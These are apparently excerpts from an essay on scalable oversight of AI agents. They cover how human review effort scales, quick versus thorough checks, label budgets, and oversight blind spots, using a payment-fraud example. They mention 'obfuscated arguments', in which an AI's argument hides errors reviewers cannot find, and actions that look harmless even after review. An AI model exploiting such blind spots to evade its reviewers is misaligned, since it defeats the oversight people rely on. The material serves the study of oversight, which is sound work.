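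*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models work in which a fixed share of an AI agent's decisions is new to it and needs human instructions. People also inspect a fixed share of its output. Human effort therefore grows in proportion to the amount of work, however capable the agent is. If 1% of decisions need five minutes of human time each, a million decisions take 833 hours and a billion take 833,000. Liang acknowledges that this growth follows almost directly from the assumptions. If the agent learned as it worked, and new decisions became rarer in inverse proportion to the number of decisions already made, the effort spent on instructions would grow only logarithmically.

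The agent can also influence which cases arrive. For example, if it holds back most large payments, fraudsters may switch to small ones. A rule that approves large payments and holds back small ones may then look best on the cases that arrive, but the fraudsters would switch back if the firm adopted it. Regret doesn't account for such reactions.

Irreversible errors need a different calculation. For ordinary payments, 92,000 queries may be far more than the firm needs, especially if it asks mainly when the leading rules disagree. It could reserve enough reviewer time for the worst case and move reviewers to other work if the query rate falls.

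### Can enough time settle every case?

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that, for early AI systems powerful enough to transform society, the main difficulty is getting enough good labels in time. These systems may not be much smarter than people. If a developer spent its whole budget on investigating one dangerous action, it would probably understand that action, but it can't do this for every action.

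On this view, the important trade-offs are among the number of labels, their cost and how quickly they arrive. If larger models learn from fewer examples, developers might do better with a few very expensive labels than with many cheap ones. Slow reviews may delay agents' actions, and late labels make online training less effective.

The noise correction helps in choosing between quick and thorough checks. A perfect two-hour check takes as long as 24 five-minute checks. Short checks with random errors provide more evidence per hour unless they are wrong more than about 40% of the time. In the running example, the firm would run out of actions to check before that point, at an error rate of about 35%. Many quick checks are therefore usually better than a few thorough ones for learning which rule is best.

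This conclusion fails if quick checks always miss the same kind of problem. A two-hour check may then be the only one that provides any evidence about it. If even unlimited time wouldn't reveal the problem, no budget is large enough. According to the essay, some actions could be too subtle for any budget, but this will probably matter less in practice. A commenter points to *obfuscated arguments*, a problem in which an AI's long argument contains a mistake that nobody can find in reasonable time, even with another AI's help.

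Such actions have the same effect as a blind spot, so the firm can't guarantee an average regret of 0.01 if they make up more than 2% of the total. Below that share, the firm may still reach its target by buying more or better labels, provided no single mistake is catastrophic.

The firm can look for such actions by having experts spend much longer than usual on a random sample of cases. If the experts can judge all 150 cases in a sample, the firm can be 95% confident that such actions make up less than 2% of the total. At two hours per case, this takes 300 hours. However, the test finds only cases that experts recognise as too difficult. If an action looks harmless even after a thorough review, they will count it as one they could judge.
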